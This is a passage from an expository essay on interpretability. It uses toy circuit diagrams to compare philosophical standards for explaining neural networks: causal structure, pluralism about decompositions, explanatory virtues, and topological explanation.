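| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true | true | true |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | false | true | false |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | false | true | false |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | false | false | false |

A is wrong on half of the new inputs, even without any intervention. The false step had no effect on the predictions until something other than x1 and x2 could raise h1.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a real failure on an unusual input. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, may classify an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label that reads "phone". Kästner and Crook say that nobody could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests, and that highlighting the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that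 respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand. Since nobody can test a model on every possible input, Kästner and Crook conclude that we also need to know how its parts work together.

The example supports looking inside the model, but it supports checking a diagram's arrows less strongly. The useful discovery was what certain neurons respond to, which concerns the diagram's labels.

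The practical standard also rules out A, since failures on new inputs are failures of prediction, but only after those failures occur. A researcher who checks the arrows can find the mistake earlier. In L, reading the weights is enough, because no weight connects x1 or x2 to h2. In a larger model, the researcher would change x1 while holding h1 fixed and see whether h2 responds.

### More than one good way to divide a network

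*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether there is a single correct structure for a diagram to match. A method may divide the same network into more or fewer features depending on its settings. Williams and colleagues think this may be a problem only if we assume that one division is right. Interpretability researchers tend to see it as a problem, and they often write as if a network had one true set of features.

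They compare this with biology. An account of a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, and another account can explain that firing in terms of ion channels. Both accounts describe mechanisms, and neither is more real than the other. Which level matters most depends on what the researcher wants to do. They therefore propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors a unique real structure.

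This is a good reason not to demand one diagram per network. As with N, a single box labelled "exclusive or" is compatible with a more detailed diagram such as D. But A divides L into the same five parts as D and connects them differently, so the two describe L at the same level and at most one can be right. We can apply structural similarity at many levels, as long as we test each diagram at the level its author chose.

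Williams and colleagues also warn against studying mechanisms separately from behaviour. Odd mistakes and patterns of breakdown can suggest which algorithm a system uses. The failures in the table above suggest that the second unit depends on a count rather than on x1 and x2 in particular, because L answers "false" whenever two or more inputs are on, whichever they are.

### Scoring an explanation on its virtues

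Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a systematic way to choose between rival explanations, and cite the dispute over how networks multiply permutations as an example of why mechanistic interpretability needs one. They first require any explanation to be about the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, make testable predictions, and trace a continuous causal chain. They then compare the explanations that qualify by their "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

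The virtues come from several traditions in the philosophy of science, and most have mathematical definitions. Four are particularly relevant here. E is the explanation, and P(x | E) is the probability of the data x if E is true.

- Accuracy is P(x | E) for the data available when someone devised the explanation.
- Fruitfulness is P(x | E) for data that became available only later.
- Co-explanation is log[P(x | E) / ∏ P(xᵢ | E)], where the xᵢ are the individual results. It measures how much better the explanation accounts for the results together than one at a time.
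- An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) − k(E), where k(E) is its complexity. No small edit gives a better balance of accuracy and simplicity.

Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. Suppose E gives each of two results a probability of ½, but implies that either both occur or neither does. The probability of both is then ½, whereas it would be ¼ if the results were independent, so the co-explanation is log₂(½ / ¼) = 1.

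We can apply the framework to A and D, which tie on accuracy because both give a probability of 1 to the 32 results in the original tests. Which of them is harder to vary therefore depends entirely on complexity. A has six arrows and D has five, but D needs a box with three values, while every box in A has two. If an extra value adds more complexity than an extra arrow, A is harder to vary even though it is false. D does better on fruitfulness once someone copies h1 alone, because A gives a probability of 0 to five of the results. Like the practical standard, fruitfulness helps only after the experiment has been run.

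Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the virtues that matter most in an explanation, but acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how to measure it. They also accept that virtues can conflict, as when a more accurate explanation is less simple. They suggest looking for the best available trade-offs, but there may be many of these, so two researchers could apply the framework carefully and still choose different diagrams. The simpler explanation may also describe the wrong mechanism, as we saw with formulas for exclusive or.

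The framework is more useful for finding faults that structural similarity would miss. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations as poor at unification, co-explanation and the use of general laws. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time, and give no extra credit to explanations that share components across related tasks. A diagram can match its part of the network perfectly without helping anyone understand the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that the field could end up like a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved. Induction heads are a promising exception, since there is evidence that models reuse them for many tasks.

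They think the best of the methods they assess is turning an explanation into a proof about the model's performance, as Wu and colleagues did for permutations. But they agree that nobody yet knows how to do this for much larger models.

### Explanations without a causal chain

We may be able to answer some questions about networks without describing a mechanism. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues that we can sometimes explain what a network does by the pattern of its connections or the shape of its data. He uses a schema from the philosopher Daniel Kostić, in which a topological property F explains an empirical property G if the system has both, G would have been different if F had been, and F answers the question of why the system has G.

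Rabiza's simplest example, taken from Olah, is a network that must separate two classes of numbers. One class lies between −⅓ and ⅓, and the other lies from −1 to −⅔ and from ⅔ to 1. If the activation functions are smooth and always increasing, a network with one hidden unit per layer cannot separate the classes, however many layers it has. Each layer either preserves or reverses the order of the numbers, so the first class stays in the middle, and no single cut-off can isolate it. A network with two hidden units can separate them. Because no choice of weights would let the narrower network succeed, the explanation relies on mathematical necessity rather than on a chain of causes.

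The same reasoning applies to L. If we delete the connection from h1 to y, the inputs reach y only through h1 and then h2. Whatever the weights are, y can then only rise, or only fall, as the weighted sum of the inputs increases. A threshold on y therefore divides the inputs with one straight line, and no straight line separates the two classes of exclusive or. So L can do the task only because h1 also connects directly to y. This explanation doesn't depend on labels or particular weights.

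A topological explanation can leave out most of what a circuit diagram contains, but it uses the arrows and they must be correct, so the mistake in A matters here too. Every route from an input to the output in A has two arrows, while the routes through h2 in L have three, so path lengths measured on A would be wrong.

Rabiza acknowledges that the evidence for larger networks is mostly correlational. In one study he discusses, Stier and Granitzer generated 10,000 network architectures and found that the more accurate ones tended to have a wider mix of short and long paths. This fits what is known about other kinds of network, but it doesn't show that changing the mix would change the accuracy.

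Gabrielsson and Carlsson came closer to an intervention. They found that the first-layer filters of image networks tend to form a loop of edge detectors at gradually changing angles. They fixed one network's filters in an ideal loop, trained the network on one collection of digit images and tested it on another. This network did substantially better than networks with random or freely learned filters. Rabiza notes that the experiment shows the benefit of adding a loop but not the effect of removing a learned one. He regards many topological accounts as "candidate explanations" until there is better evidence that the topology makes a difference.

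Some philosophers think such explanations are really mechanistic. The loop experiment is compatible with this view, because fixing the filters in a loop also gives the network good edge detectors, and a mechanist could attribute the result to those detectors. Rabiza replies that topology provides the explanation even in mixed cases, and that the two kinds of explanation answer different questions. The division seems clear enough for L. The connections alone explain why L could not compute exclusive or without a direct route from h1 to y. To explain why L outputs "false" on (1,1), we also need the weights and the states of h1 and h2.
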